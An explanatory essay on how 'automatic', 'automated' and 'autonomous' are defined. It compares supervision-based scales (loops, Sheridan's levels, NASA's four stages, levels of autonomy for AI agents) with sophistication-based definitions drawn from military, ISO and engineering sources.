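# Human Supervision and Task Complexity: What "Automatic", "Automated" and "Autonomous" Mean

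## The terms and the two questions behind them

"Automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" all describe machines that do something without a person doing it for them. Engineers, armed forces, carmakers, software companies and legislators use these words, often as if everyone agreed on their meanings. "Autonomous" causes the most confusion. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) defines autonomy, in its simplest form, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, but notes that "autonomous robot" can mean a household vacuum cleaner to one listener and a killer robot from a film to another.

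Two sources label the land mine differently. Davison, in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list the mine with the toaster and the trip wire as an "automatic" device. On their scale, "automatic" is at the bottom and "autonomous" is near the top, so a mine cannot be both.

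These sources agree on how a mine works. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) gives the whole decision process as a single rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilogrammes, detonate. Davison focuses on what people do after they lay the mine. They do nothing further and do not know whom it will strike or when, and the victim sets it off. When Scharre and Horowitz call the mine automatic, they are looking at the mechanism between the footstep and the explosion, which is minimal.

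People use "autonomous" to answer two different questions: who watches a machine or can stop it, and how complex its task is. A reader who sees the word alone cannot tell which question the writer is answering.

### Who watches, and who can stop it

A machine's supervision level is how far a human approves, monitors or can stop what it does while it runs. The usual terms describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the machine takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. The plainest wording is in *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk Scharre gave to diplomats for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

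With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a human to act before it continues. For example, a supermarket self-checkout halts at a bottle of wine until an assistant approves the sale. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting, while a human watches and can intervene. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, while an attentive driver can brake at any moment. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no human can intervene during the task, as when a mechanical thermostat heats a house whose owners are on holiday. Scharre also calls these arrangements "semi-autonomous", "supervised autonomous" and "fully autonomous", terms that don't indicate how clever the machine is.

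"Out of the loop" refers only to the time between switching the machine on and the end of its task. A person still has to set the thermostat or lay the mine beforehand.

The three terms also don't clearly cover every case. Suppose a washing machine is running while its owner reads in the next room. The owner could stop it, so is not out of the loop, but is not watching it, so is not quite on the loop either. Writers classify such cases differently. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, cite a 2018 definition for vehicles under which a driver who is not monitoring the road is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel.

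Some of this looseness goes back to the origin of the terms. Anderson and Fort traced "human in the loop" to American control engineering of the 1950s and found its first clear printed use in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report. The engineers mainly wanted to make missile fire-control systems precise and stable, rather than to protect people from them. They treated the human operator as one more component, ideally with a job no more complicated than an amplifier's. Later writers stretched the phrase to cover simulations with live participants, people who train a machine-learning algorithm, and human involvement of any kind. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI defined it as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. That definition would cover a machine that never waits for human input, which by Scharre's wording has a human on the loop at most.

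Another difficulty is deciding which process the loop covers. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the vocabulary from American defence policy, uses the example of adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because they steer and decide when to switch the system on and off. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. DiNapoli adds that the terms set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement, so an operator who approves everything unread is as much "in the loop" as one who checks each item. Naming the process first removes the ambiguity about cruise control, but it does not set a standard for the human's involvement.

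### From automatic to autonomous

Machine complexity is how sophisticated the machine's own decision process is. In this sense, "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" describe increasing levels of sophistication, which Scharre and Horowitz illustrate with thermostats. An old mechanical thermostat is automatic because it gives a simple, fixed response to an input, closing a switch when the room cools. A programmable thermostat is automated because it follows a larger set of rules written in advance, such as one timetable for weekdays and another for weekends. The Nest "learning thermostat" is autonomous in this sense because it directs itself in ways that its rules do not plainly fix. It builds its own timetable from the way the occupants adjust it, so nobody could predict from its code alone what temperature it will set on a given day.

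This usage is common but not uniform. Scharre and Horowitz write that the grades have no clear boundaries and that people may disagree about any given system. They classed self-driving cars as "automated", where many people would now say "autonomous".

The lower boundary gives less trouble. SIPRI keeps "automatic" for systems that step through a fixed procedure and cannot cope with uncertainty in their surroundings, and offers the factory robot arm as its example. The line between "automated" and "autonomous" is the contentious one, and there are at least four positions on it:

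- Some experts whom SIPRI reports see no difference of kind. An autonomous system is an automated one with more intelligence and more control over itself.
- Andrew Williams, whom SIPRI quotes, draws the line at predictability and intent. Anyone who knows the rules of an automated system can predict its output. An autonomous system works from a higher-level aim and chooses among courses of action, so that its overall activity is predictable but its individual actions may not be.
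- Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, looks at the observer's knowledge. If we know for sure how a system will behave in a given situation, that is automation; if we are unsure, it is autonomy. It seems to follow that one machine could be automated for its designer and autonomous for its buyer.
- JAPCC (2012), a paper by Major André Haider for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, holds that any system bound by a set of rules is merely automated, however broad the rules. Haider thought that the technology of the time was far from producing anything that deserved the higher word.

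Official standards do not settle what the words mean, because two vocabularies from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define them differently. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, "without human intervention". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) uses the same three words to define "automated". It treats "automatic" and "automated" as one term, which removes the lower step of the scale, and reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight.

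A robot vacuum cleaner has autonomy in the robotics vocabulary because it senses the furniture and cleans the floor without help. Since it cannot switch from cleaning to another job, it is automated and has no autonomy in the AI vocabulary.

Each standard also mixes the two questions. A note in the robotics vocabulary suggests grading autonomy by both the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from humans. The AI vocabulary requires a system that can reset its own goals, which concerns sophistication, and can do so without oversight, which concerns supervision.

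### The machine, the job and the part

The question "How complex is what it does?" is ambiguous because it can refer to the machine or to the job. Task complexity is how many steps, dependencies and uncertainties the job contains, whatever machine does it. Replacing a mechanical thermostat with a learning one raises machine complexity considerably, but the job is still the simple one of keeping some rooms comfortable.

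Task complexity can be measured, at least roughly, without reference to the machine. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes software tasks by how long a human would need for them, and The Decoder's coverage of how people use coding agents includes an estimate of this kind. Human time is only a stand-in for complexity, though, since sorting ten thousand receipts takes a person days but isn't intricate.

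Neither kind of complexity measures danger. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both use very simple mechanical switches and leave the human out of the loop once they are running, but their risks are vastly different because the switches control different things.

The remaining distinction is between a whole system and one of its functions, meaning one particular thing it does, such as steering or selecting a target. In a modern car, the anti-lock brakes release and grip again faster than any driver could approve, the cruise control keeps its distance while the driver watches, and the driver steers. No single supervision level describes that car. The same is true of a self-driving car that chooses its own lane and perhaps its own route, because a passenger still picks the destination. In a weapon, which function is autonomous can matter more than anything else about the machine.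 SIPRI observes that self-navigation may raise no serious ethical or legal problem, whereas self-targeting does. MCDC's *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, guidance from a multinational military project, accordingly allows the word "autonomy" to apply to a system, a platform or a specific function.

### Six machines and three views

A handful of machines will do to test these distinctions.

- A mechanical thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough.
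- A washing machine works through a stored programme of filling, heating, rinsing and spinning, and newer ones sense the load and adjust the programme to it.
- A land mine explodes when something presses on it with enough weight, possibly years after the people who laid it have left.
- A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft with nobody aboard that a person flies over a data link, with that person in control of any weapon it carries.
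- A driver-assistance system, such as adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, handles part of the driving while a human in the driver's seat watches and can take over.
- An AI coding agent is a program built around a language model that writes, runs and corrects software by issuing commands on a computer.

The coding agent's supervision level is a setting. In the "Manual" mode of Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the user reviews every action and so is in the loop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 2026 new sessions on most of its individual and team plans start in a different mode. In this mode, an automated check examines each action, allows those it classes as safe and blocks the risky ones. A user who watches the screen is then on the loop. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session,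 the agent goes back to asking for approval, so the supervision level can change during a job. SIPRI calls this kind of switching "sliding autonomy".

Switching modes changes what the agent is permitted to do unaided. Its capability, meaning what it can do unaided, stays the same because the underlying model has not been replaced with a cleverer one.

There are three competing views of what "autonomous" should mean. In the first, autonomy depends on supervision, and a machine is autonomous to the extent that it performs its task without a human who approves, monitors or can stop it. In the second, autonomy depends on sophistication, and a machine is autonomous only if it directs itself in ways its rules do not plainly determine, whether or not anyone is watching. Scharre and Horowitz set out the third view, that the supervision level, the complexity of the machine and the function are independent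 dimensions, so a speaker should state each separately instead of using a single scale.

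## Autonomy as freedom from human supervision

Anyone who licenses a machine, insures it or investigates its accidents needs to know whether people can refuse or halt its actions. After an accident, anyone who could have done so should be questioned, or, if nobody could, whoever designed the machine, set its limits and switched it on. The best reason to measure autonomy only by the human's role is that it provides this information directly.

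Measuring autonomy by freedom from human supervision also avoids a long argument about intelligence. An inspector can learn from the controls and the manual whether a machine waits for a button press. To judge whether it "directs itself", the inspector would first have to choose among engineers' several definitions of self-direction.

In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a collection of essays for NATO, Williams distinguishes "automatic" from "autonomous" at some length, then concludes that the difference is "almost irrelevant" to anyone deciding how much human control is appropriate. He also warns against judging human control by whether anyone is aboard. A Predator drone carries no one, but an operator and a large ground crew run it, so he calls the aircraft unmanned and the system manned. He thinks legal responsibility for harm may depend on who was in control, which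 would require distinguishing a "pilot" from a "programmer".

### Sheridan's ten levels

The best-known scale of this kind came out of work on submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Later writers usually quote the version in Sheridan's 1992 book. Suppose that a vehicle has found a lost instrument on the seabed, and somebody or something has to choose how the arm will grip it. The ten levels then run like this:

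1. The computer gives no help, and the operator does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible grips.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It grips the instrument, and always tells the operator afterwards.
8. It grips the instrument, and tells the operator only if asked.
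9. It grips the instrument, and tells the operator only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the operator.

Up to level 4, the computer only helps with the choice, and the operator still moves the arm. From level 5, the computer also executes actions. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) divide the scale at this point in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. They take levels 2 to 4 to describe who makes the decision and levels 5 to 9 to describe how it is carried out, with levels 1 and 10 as the limits of both.

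If the operator doesn't respond, the arm stays still at level 5 but moves at level 6. From level 7, the operator can no longer veto the movement. The arm acts the same way at levels 7, 8 and 9, but the operator learns less about what it does with each level.

The human is in the loop up to level 5 of Sheridan's scale and on the loop at level 6. Level 7 is harder to place, because an operator who learns that the arm has closed can't refuse that grip but may be able to stop the arm before it lifts. The scale describes one decision at a time, so whether this operator is still on the loop depends on whether the process in question is the grip or the whole recovery.

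The numbers only rank the levels. Williams points out that the distance between two levels has no meaning, so level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3. For example, moving from level 2 to level 3 shortens the list of options, while moving from level 6 to level 7 removes the human's power to refuse.

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research has a shorter scale, which Williams and Scharre reproduce. It has six levels:

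1. Human operated: everything the system does results directly from what a human starts.
2. Human assisted: the system adds to what a person is doing but cannot act without that person's input.
3. Human delegated: the system handles limited control tasks, such as automatic flight control, once a person has switched them on.
4. Human supervised: the system does a wide variety of things within a human's directions, and the supervisor can follow its workings and redirect it.
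5. Mixed initiative: the human or the system can start an action.
6. Fully autonomous: the system needs no human intervention for any activity its designers intended, in any conditions they planned for.

A system at the top of this scale, "fully autonomous" in the Navy's sense, doesn't need a human, but a human may still be able to stop it at any moment. At the top of Sheridan's scale, level 10, the computer ignores the human. An investigator can therefore tell from Sheridan's top level, but not from the Navy's, whether anyone could have stopped the machine.

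The two scales can also classify the brakes of an ordinary car differently. The Navy table lists anti-skid brakes as "human assisted" because they do nothing until the driver brakes. But nobody approves each release of the brake, so skid prevention alone would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan's scale. Both classifications are reasonable, since the first describes braking and the second describes skid prevention.

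### Four stages instead of one number

Sheridan's scale mostly covers choosing and acting, but a machine can also take over the work that comes before a choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The model was intended as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

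Proud and colleagues turned a similar division into a working tool at NASA while designing flight-management software for a planned crewed spacecraft, the Orbital Space Plane. They named their stages "observe", "orient", "decide" and "act", after a model of human decision-making by the military strategist John Boyd. Each stage has its own scale of eight levels. At levels 1 and 2, the human does the work and the computer is secondary. At levels 3 to 5, the computer works with the human. At levels 6 to 8, the computer works independently, and as the level rises, the human sees less and loses the power to override.

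The "act" levels distinguish the human's power to veto an action before the computer executes it from the power to override it afterwards. At level 3 the computer waits for approval. At levels 4 and 5 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action. The time limit is fixed in advance at level 4 and depends on the circumstances at level 5. At levels 6 and 7 the human has no veto but can still override the action after the computer has executed it. At level 8 the human can no longer override it either.

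To see why the stages matter, suppose an engine is failing during launch and the spacecraft has to abort its ascent and head for a landing site. The table applies the levels of Proud and colleagues to two imaginary designs for the abort system.

| Stage | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Observe: monitor the engines | Level 7. The computer filters the readings, and the crew sees only a sign that the program is running. | Level 2. The crew monitors the readings, with the computer as a backup. |
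| Orient: predict which sites are within reach | Level 7. The crew sees a prediction only if it meets conditions set in advance. | Level 2. The crew makes the predictions, with the computer as a backup. |
| Decide: rank the sites | Level 2. The crew ranks them and can use the computer as a tool. | Level 7. The computer ranks them and shows a short list without its reasons. |
| Act: start the abort | Level 2. The crew starts it, with the computer as a backup. | Level 7. The computer starts it and informs the crew only if the context requires. The crew can override it afterwards. |

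Both designs average 4.5. In design A, the crew has full authority over the abort but must use it based on information that a computer selected without the crew seeing how. In design B, the crew knows the state of the engines but may learn only later where the spacecraft is going. Someone who saw only the average could not tell which design it described. Another reason not to average, given by Proud and colleagues, is that a 5 for acting differs from a 5 for orienting in cost and training requirements.

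One of their illustrations shows why the "decide" stage matters. The data indicate that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the software ranks Morón, in Spain, as the best landing site. This ranking omits the thrust the engine will still deliver in those 20 seconds and the secondary engines that will then ignite. A human who takes both into account knows that Zaragoza is the better choice, and once the engine has shut down, the software also ranks Zaragoza first. Under design B, the computer could have begun an abort to Morón by then.

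The NASA team asked designers to choose a level for each function by filling in a questionnaire, which had 35 questions in the version for "decide" functions. The answers set two limits, one for how much autonomy people would trust and one for how much would be worth its cost, and the lower limit applies. In the first results, functions used during ascent tended to be rated more autonomous than those for other phases of flight, because ascent allows so little time. "Decide" functions tended to score lowest in every phase, which the team attributed to NASA's long habit of leaving most decisions to people. The team had not yet calibrated the scoring, so these results show only how autonomous the functions are relative to one another.

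Some critics still objected after the scale was split. Williams reports that a US Defense Science Board task force reviewed the work on levels in 2012 and judged it unhelpful for design. The task force thought the levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to its collaboration with the operator, and it noted that a system could be at several levels at once during a mission. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, found that such models did little to predict how well people and automation perform together. Their finding is a reason not to use levels to forecast performance, but it is not an objection to using them to record who holds a veto.

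### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) apply the same approach to software. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and grade it by the user's remaining role.

The running example keeps everything else fixed. The agent is built on a model that can operate a computer through its screen, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents on a machine it shares with the user. The user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

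At level 1 the user is an operator. They plan the research and do most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The user also divides up the work, perhaps giving the agent the reports to read and doing the data analysis themselves. Both then work in parallel. The user can rewrite anything the agent produces and take over its part at any time.

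At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent now plans and carries out most of the work, but asks the user which parts of the literature to explore and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.

At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without inviting comment and consults the user only when it is stuck or needs permission, for example at a login screen. Users can specify beforehand which actions need their approval. A level 3 agent might ask what the final report should look like, whereas a level 4 agent might choose a casual, bullet-pointed document itself and ask the user to approve it.

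At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the request into a finished report, with code and figures, and works around any obstacle by itself. The user can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues call a level 5 agent "fully autonomous", although they list an off-switch as a control it must have. If someone is monitoring the agent's log and is ready to use that switch, the human is on the loop. Scharre uses "fully autonomous" to mean that no human can intervene. So even people who agree to measure autonomy by the human's role may differ on whether the phrase can describe a machine that someone can switch off.

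A low level does not guarantee human supervision, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, becoming that agent's user. If the chatbot directs every step, the medical agent is at level 1, even if no human sees any of those steps. Feng and colleagues also list "meaningless rubber stamping" by users among the unsolved problems of level 4.

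Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

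The claim is convincing when it comes to adding supervision. Developers can always require an agent to ask the user, and coding agents with selectable modes run the same model under different amounts of supervision. Developers have less freedom to reduce supervision, because removing the user from a weak agent's work doesn't make the agent any better at finishing it. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.

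The test they propose makes the two harder to separate. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. An agent will fail the first round if it stops to ask for permission or if it isn't good enough at the tasks. Without a record of what help each agent needed and why, a low level could reflect either the developer's design or the agent's limits.

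They also suggest that an outside body could use the levels to issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. If the developer added a tool, the certificate would need renewing.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five levels in a method for sorting agents by risk. Levels 1 and 2 correspond to low risk, levels 3 and 4 to medium and level 5 to high. The framework also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions are reversible. A borderline agent can move from low to medium risk if it is at level 3 or 4. A level 5 agent goes into the high tier whatever its other scores, and the controls for that tier include third-party validation.

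### Authority within limits

Aerospace engineers have reached a similar position. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), acknowledges that any discussion of autonomy will probably start an argument about definitions. The paper defines an aircraft or spacecraft as autonomous if it pursues its goals "within delegated and bounded authority" and works either independently or with "limited external control or direct human intervention". The system does not have to be intelligent or contain components that learn.

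The task force adds that systems can be autonomous without AI, and that not every AI system is autonomous. A decision aid may perform a sophisticated analysis of a situation and recommend what to do, but it does not act. Sheridan's scale has the same boundary between levels 4 and 5.

The numbered scales describe what a human does while the machine is running. The reference to authority also covers what somebody decided beforehand, which the scales mostly leave out. If an aircraft may fly without contact for an hour but only inside a certain block of airspace, somebody chose the block and the hour and can be asked to justify both. The definition's weak point is "limited external control". It doesn't specify how much control is allowed, so two engineers could apply it to the same aircraft and disagree.

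The functional requirements that AIAA lists after the definition also reintroduce some machine complexity. The first is that the system must be informed of its own state and the state of its environment. A garden sprinkler on a timer operates independently, but it would fail this requirement because it waters the lawn even in the rain.

### The top score for a trivial appliance

Most scales of human involvement have no such requirement, and this is the source of the main objection to them. A washing machine in an empty house needs nobody's approval, so it gets a top score, while a spacecraft computer that consults its crew does not. The Navy's wording makes a top score especially easy to reach, because a system is fully autonomous if it needs no help with its designed activities, and a machine designed to do almost nothing can meet that standard. Many people take such results as a sign that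 the scale measures something other than autonomy.

The calculator agent shows that the objection can matter in practice. If its developer built it to run with no user involvement and graded it at level 5, the framework of Liu and colleagues would put it in the same tier as an unsupervised agent that trades shares. They deliberately chose a risk-averse method, so they might accept occasional false alarms, but somebody would still have to pay for the calculator's outside validation.

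Defenders of the scales can reply that they were not meant to rank machines. Proud and colleagues complain that designers had been asking "Is my system smarter than yours?" instead of how autonomous the system should be. Their tool helps divide work between people and computers, function by function, and they found that complete autonomy was often impractical. Feng and colleagues likewise say that a more autonomous agent is not necessarily a better one. On this reading, the washing machine's score correctly and usefully shows that nobody has to stand beside it.

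The reply is right about the purpose of the scales, but it depends on the reader knowing that purpose. Someone who reads "level 5" or "fully autonomous" in a brochure is unlikely to think of a calculator. Proud and colleagues themselves call the word "autonomous" dangerous, because people typically take it to mean that the computer has complete responsibility.

In this approach, the machine's complexity helps determine the level of automation. The NASA questionnaire covers how hard a function is to design, how likely it is to meet an unforeseen situation, and how many lines of code it will need. It also covers whether the function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. If it isn't, the notes to the questionnaire rule out a high level of automation. Williams, by contrast, treats that unpredictability as a mark of autonomy. The same unpredictability could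 therefore make a function autonomous by his definition and lead the NASA team to keep it under close human supervision.

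## Autonomy as sophistication of the machine

Fire alarms and airbags have acted without human control for decades, but people rarely call them autonomous. A glossary entry on autonomous systems from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, uses them to show that acting alone is not enough to make a system autonomous. The designer of a fire alarm can specify in advance what it should do in each situation it can detect. Nobody can do this for a car crossing a city, because too many different situations might arise. The developers have to give the car a general way to work out what to do, so even they can't always predict how it will behave.

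The best reason to reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves is that anyone who tests, buys or insures such a machine needs to know that it does. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, points out that if autonomy means only acting without an operator, no clear line separates it from automation, because automated systems also act without one. The word would then apply to a fire alarm as well as to the car, and a buyer couldn't tell from the label which of them directs itself.

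### Why self-direction changes testing

When engineers know all of a machine's rules, they can design a test for each. A mechanical thermostat set to 20 degrees should turn the heating on just below that temperature and off just above it, and a few readings on either side will show whether it does. Testers have no such list of rules for a machine that works out its own actions, so they have to try it in a sample of situations and estimate how it will behave in the rest.

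Suppose a delivery robot would act dangerously in 1% of the situations it will meet. If testers try it in 100 situations chosen at random, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that they see nothing wrong. With 300 situations, the chance is still about 5%. If the robot also learns on the job, some of the earlier results describe behaviour that has since changed. The 2019 essay adds that freezing a trained system before release does not solve the problem. Engineers in 2019 had few methods for establishing how learning systems, frozen or not, worked or whether they would keep performing as intended.

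The difference also matters after an accident. Investigators can look for a mistake in a rule that a programmer wrote for the situation, but if the machine learned its behaviour, the developers may have followed the best available methods and still be unable to guarantee what it will do. The bidt entry concludes that any negligence then lies in selling the system without an adequate justification for relying on it.

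The same entry concedes that if a machine kills someone, the relatives probably care little whether its programming was explicit, and are often more interested in who is responsible. The machine's self-direction helps explain why nobody foresaw the death, but it doesn't show who could have prevented it.

### Following rules or understanding intent

The best-known official version of this view is in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, military doctrine that the ministry has since replaced with a broader publication on air power. It defined an automated system as one "programmed to logically follow a predefined set of rules" in response to its sensors, and an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". SIPRI credits this contrast between rules and intent to Williams, but it comes from the ministry, and Williams quotes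 the same wording from its earlier guidance.

For example, a commander might send two drones to inspect a bridge. The first is automated: it has a list of coordinates and an instruction to turn back when its fuel falls below a quarter. The second is told only to find out whether lorries can cross, so it must decide where to look from, whether to fly below the cloud, and when it has seen enough. The commander can predict that the second drone will inspect the bridge, but not from which side.

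An autonomous system in this sense doesn't depend on human oversight, but the definition allows that oversight "may still be present". The second drone would therefore still be autonomous if an officer watched its whole flight, ready to recall it.

The UK Ministry of Defence said its definitions mattered because it had tied them to its policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law. It warned staff that manufacturers can use any terms they like, and often call systems autonomous that the British armed forces would consider automated. Its examples of automated functions included take-off and landing, holding a height or speed, and operating sensors. Critics such as Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, objected that the ministry's definition of "autonomous" set a possibly unattainable standard and differed from those of many other states, which matters in arms talks.

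The British definition is hard to apply because it relies on the word "understanding" without giving an inspector a way to test for it. A coding agent told to "make this page load faster" will examine the page, choose among several remedies and try another if the first doesn't work. The agent meets the definition if acting suitably on an instruction counts as understanding it. Otherwise, it is unclear what an inspector could observe to decide whether the agent understands.

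*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) avoids the problem by leaving understanding out of its definition. It defines an autonomous system as one that can achieve a given goal independently of human input while conforming to rules that constrain its behaviour. Its example is a bricklaying machine that can build a wall in many different situations and from many materials while following the plans and the building code. Such a machine must also detect when its goal conflicts with its rules, and "fail" gracefully. For example, if the plans specify a wall higher than the code allows, it might stop and report the conflict.

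This definition also provides a reply to Haider, who held that any system bound by rules is merely automated. Rules can limit what a machine does and still leave it a lot to work out, just as a building code rules out some walls without specifying where to put each brick.

### Scales of sophistication

In 2004, a study group of the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, which gathers the views of industry for the alliance, proposed four levels for unmanned aircraft. Williams and Scharre reproduce them:

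1. Remotely controlled system: its behaviour depends on the operator's input.
2. Automated system: its behaviour depends on fixed, pre-programmed functions.
3. Autonomous non-learning system: it pursues a goal, using fixed functions or a fixed set of rules.
4. Autonomous learning system: it can modify the rules that define its behaviour, within a set of higher rules that it cannot change.

The boundary between automated and autonomous falls between levels 2 and 3. The programming is fixed at both levels, but it specifies the machine's reactions at level 2 and its goal at level 3. A drone that follows a list of coordinates is at level 2. A drone that plans its own route to the bridge by a fixed method is at level 3, and one that also revises the method after each flight is at level 4.

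The group judged that nearly all unmanned aircraft of its time were at level 1 or 2. It also thought that autonomy changes how a human interacts with the system without removing the human from the loop. Only the bottom of the scale is defined by who is in control. Levels 2 to 4 are defined by what determines the machine's behaviour, so they do not show whether anyone is watching it.

Clough, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, developed a longer scale for unmanned aircraft in the early 2000s, with eleven levels from 0 to 10. Such scales were partly meant to let defence leaders and designers track whether research programmes were making systems more autonomous. At level 0, a remote pilot flies the aircraft. At level 1, the aircraft carries out a mission planned beforehand, and at level 2 it can detect a fault and switch to another plan that someone has prepared or uploaded. At level 3,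 it works out how serious the fault is and abandons a mission it can no longer complete. At level 4, it replans its own route in response to events.

From level 5 upwards, the aircraft work in groups. At levels 5 and 6, they coordinate their movements and avoid collisions. At levels 7 to 9, they predict what the enemy will do, infer intentions and eventually choose their own tactical targets. A level 10 aircraft is "fully autonomous", meaning it is aware of everything in the battlespace and needs little guidance.

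The scale supports the argument about testing. Williams assumes that an aircraft at a lower level would be easier to prove safe, and notes that new abilities may bring new hazards. At level 7, for example, an aircraft that wrongly predicts where the two sides will be could attack a friendly position. But sophistication can also prevent accidents. A purely remote-controlled aircraft that loses its radio link cannot return to base, so Williams questions whether it can ever be fail-safe.

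The higher levels of Clough's scale require cooperation with other aircraft, so an aircraft that flew alone over the Arctic for a month without any contact would probably not get past level 4. A member of a well-coordinated formation could be at level 6 even with a supervisor on duty throughout. The scale measures the complexity of the job as well as that of the machine, and a single number doesn't show how much each contributed.

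### Choosing its own goal

The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 has the most demanding definition. It reserves "autonomous" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without oversight. The opposite of autonomy is "heteronomy", which means operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. Both terms come from moral philosophy, where a will is autonomous if it follows principles it has chosen itself.

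Working out how to reach a goal is therefore not enough to make a system autonomous. The vocabulary defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. A coding agent that works alone all night and solves problems its user had not thought of is still automated unless it can also decide to do a different job.

An absence of control is also not enough to make a system autonomous. A 2023 draft standard on the controllability of AI systems, also from ISO/IEC, places heteronomous systems on a spectrum from direct control to no external control. This fits the definition of autonomy, because a machine that nobody controls may still be unable to change its goal. It is harder to reconcile with the definition of heteronomy, because a system under no external control doesn't seem to be under an external constraint.

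The bidt entry objects that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others in which people set the goal beforehand. Acatech, the German academy of engineering, for instance, calls a system autonomous if it can achieve a predetermined goal independently, adapting to the situation without human control or detailed programming. The entry also asks how a machine's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building the machine. The ISO/IEC definition identifies an important category, because a system that could change its own purpose would need unusual safeguards. However, few products that anyone would want to sell would meet the definition.

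Whether a self-driving car is automated or autonomous depends on which of these definitions is used. Suppose a car can take a passenger to any address in a city without a driver, and its software changes only when the manufacturer updates it. Under the ISO/IEC definition it is automated, because the passenger chooses the destination, the manufacturer chooses the city, and the car can change neither. The standard's section on such cars is headed "Automated vehicles". Haider would also call the car automated, because it follows rules. In the NATO group's scheme, however, it is autonomous at level 3, because it pursues a goal with fixed software. Under the British definition, the answer depends on whether an address counts as "higher-level intent".

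### Same inputs, different outputs

In his chapter in Williams and Scharre, Williams tries to identify what separates automatic processes from autonomous ones. He gives an automatic process three marks:

- It is unconscious and involves no actual decision making.
- It only simulates choice, by following fixed rules that turn a restricted set of inputs into a limited, deterministic range of outputs.
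- Once it has started, it runs without human intervention and cannot deviate from its programming.

An autonomous system governs itself, makes decisions, and produces probabilistic outputs. For Williams, the main difference from an automatic system is that an autonomous one may respond differently to identical inputs in identical conditions.

This claim is attractive because a tester can easily check it by running the machine twice and comparing the results. It would be harder to find out whether the machine's decisions are "actual" or simulated.

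However, the check gives the wrong answer in simple cases. A device that generates random numbers from electrical noise passes because it produces a different number each time someone presses the button, although it has no goal and chooses nothing. A route planner may compare millions of routes, allowing for traffic, tolls and the driver's working hours, but if its method is deterministic, it fails because it always returns the same route for the same data. Yet the planner selects a course of action to meet a goal, which is much closer to what people mean by self-direction.

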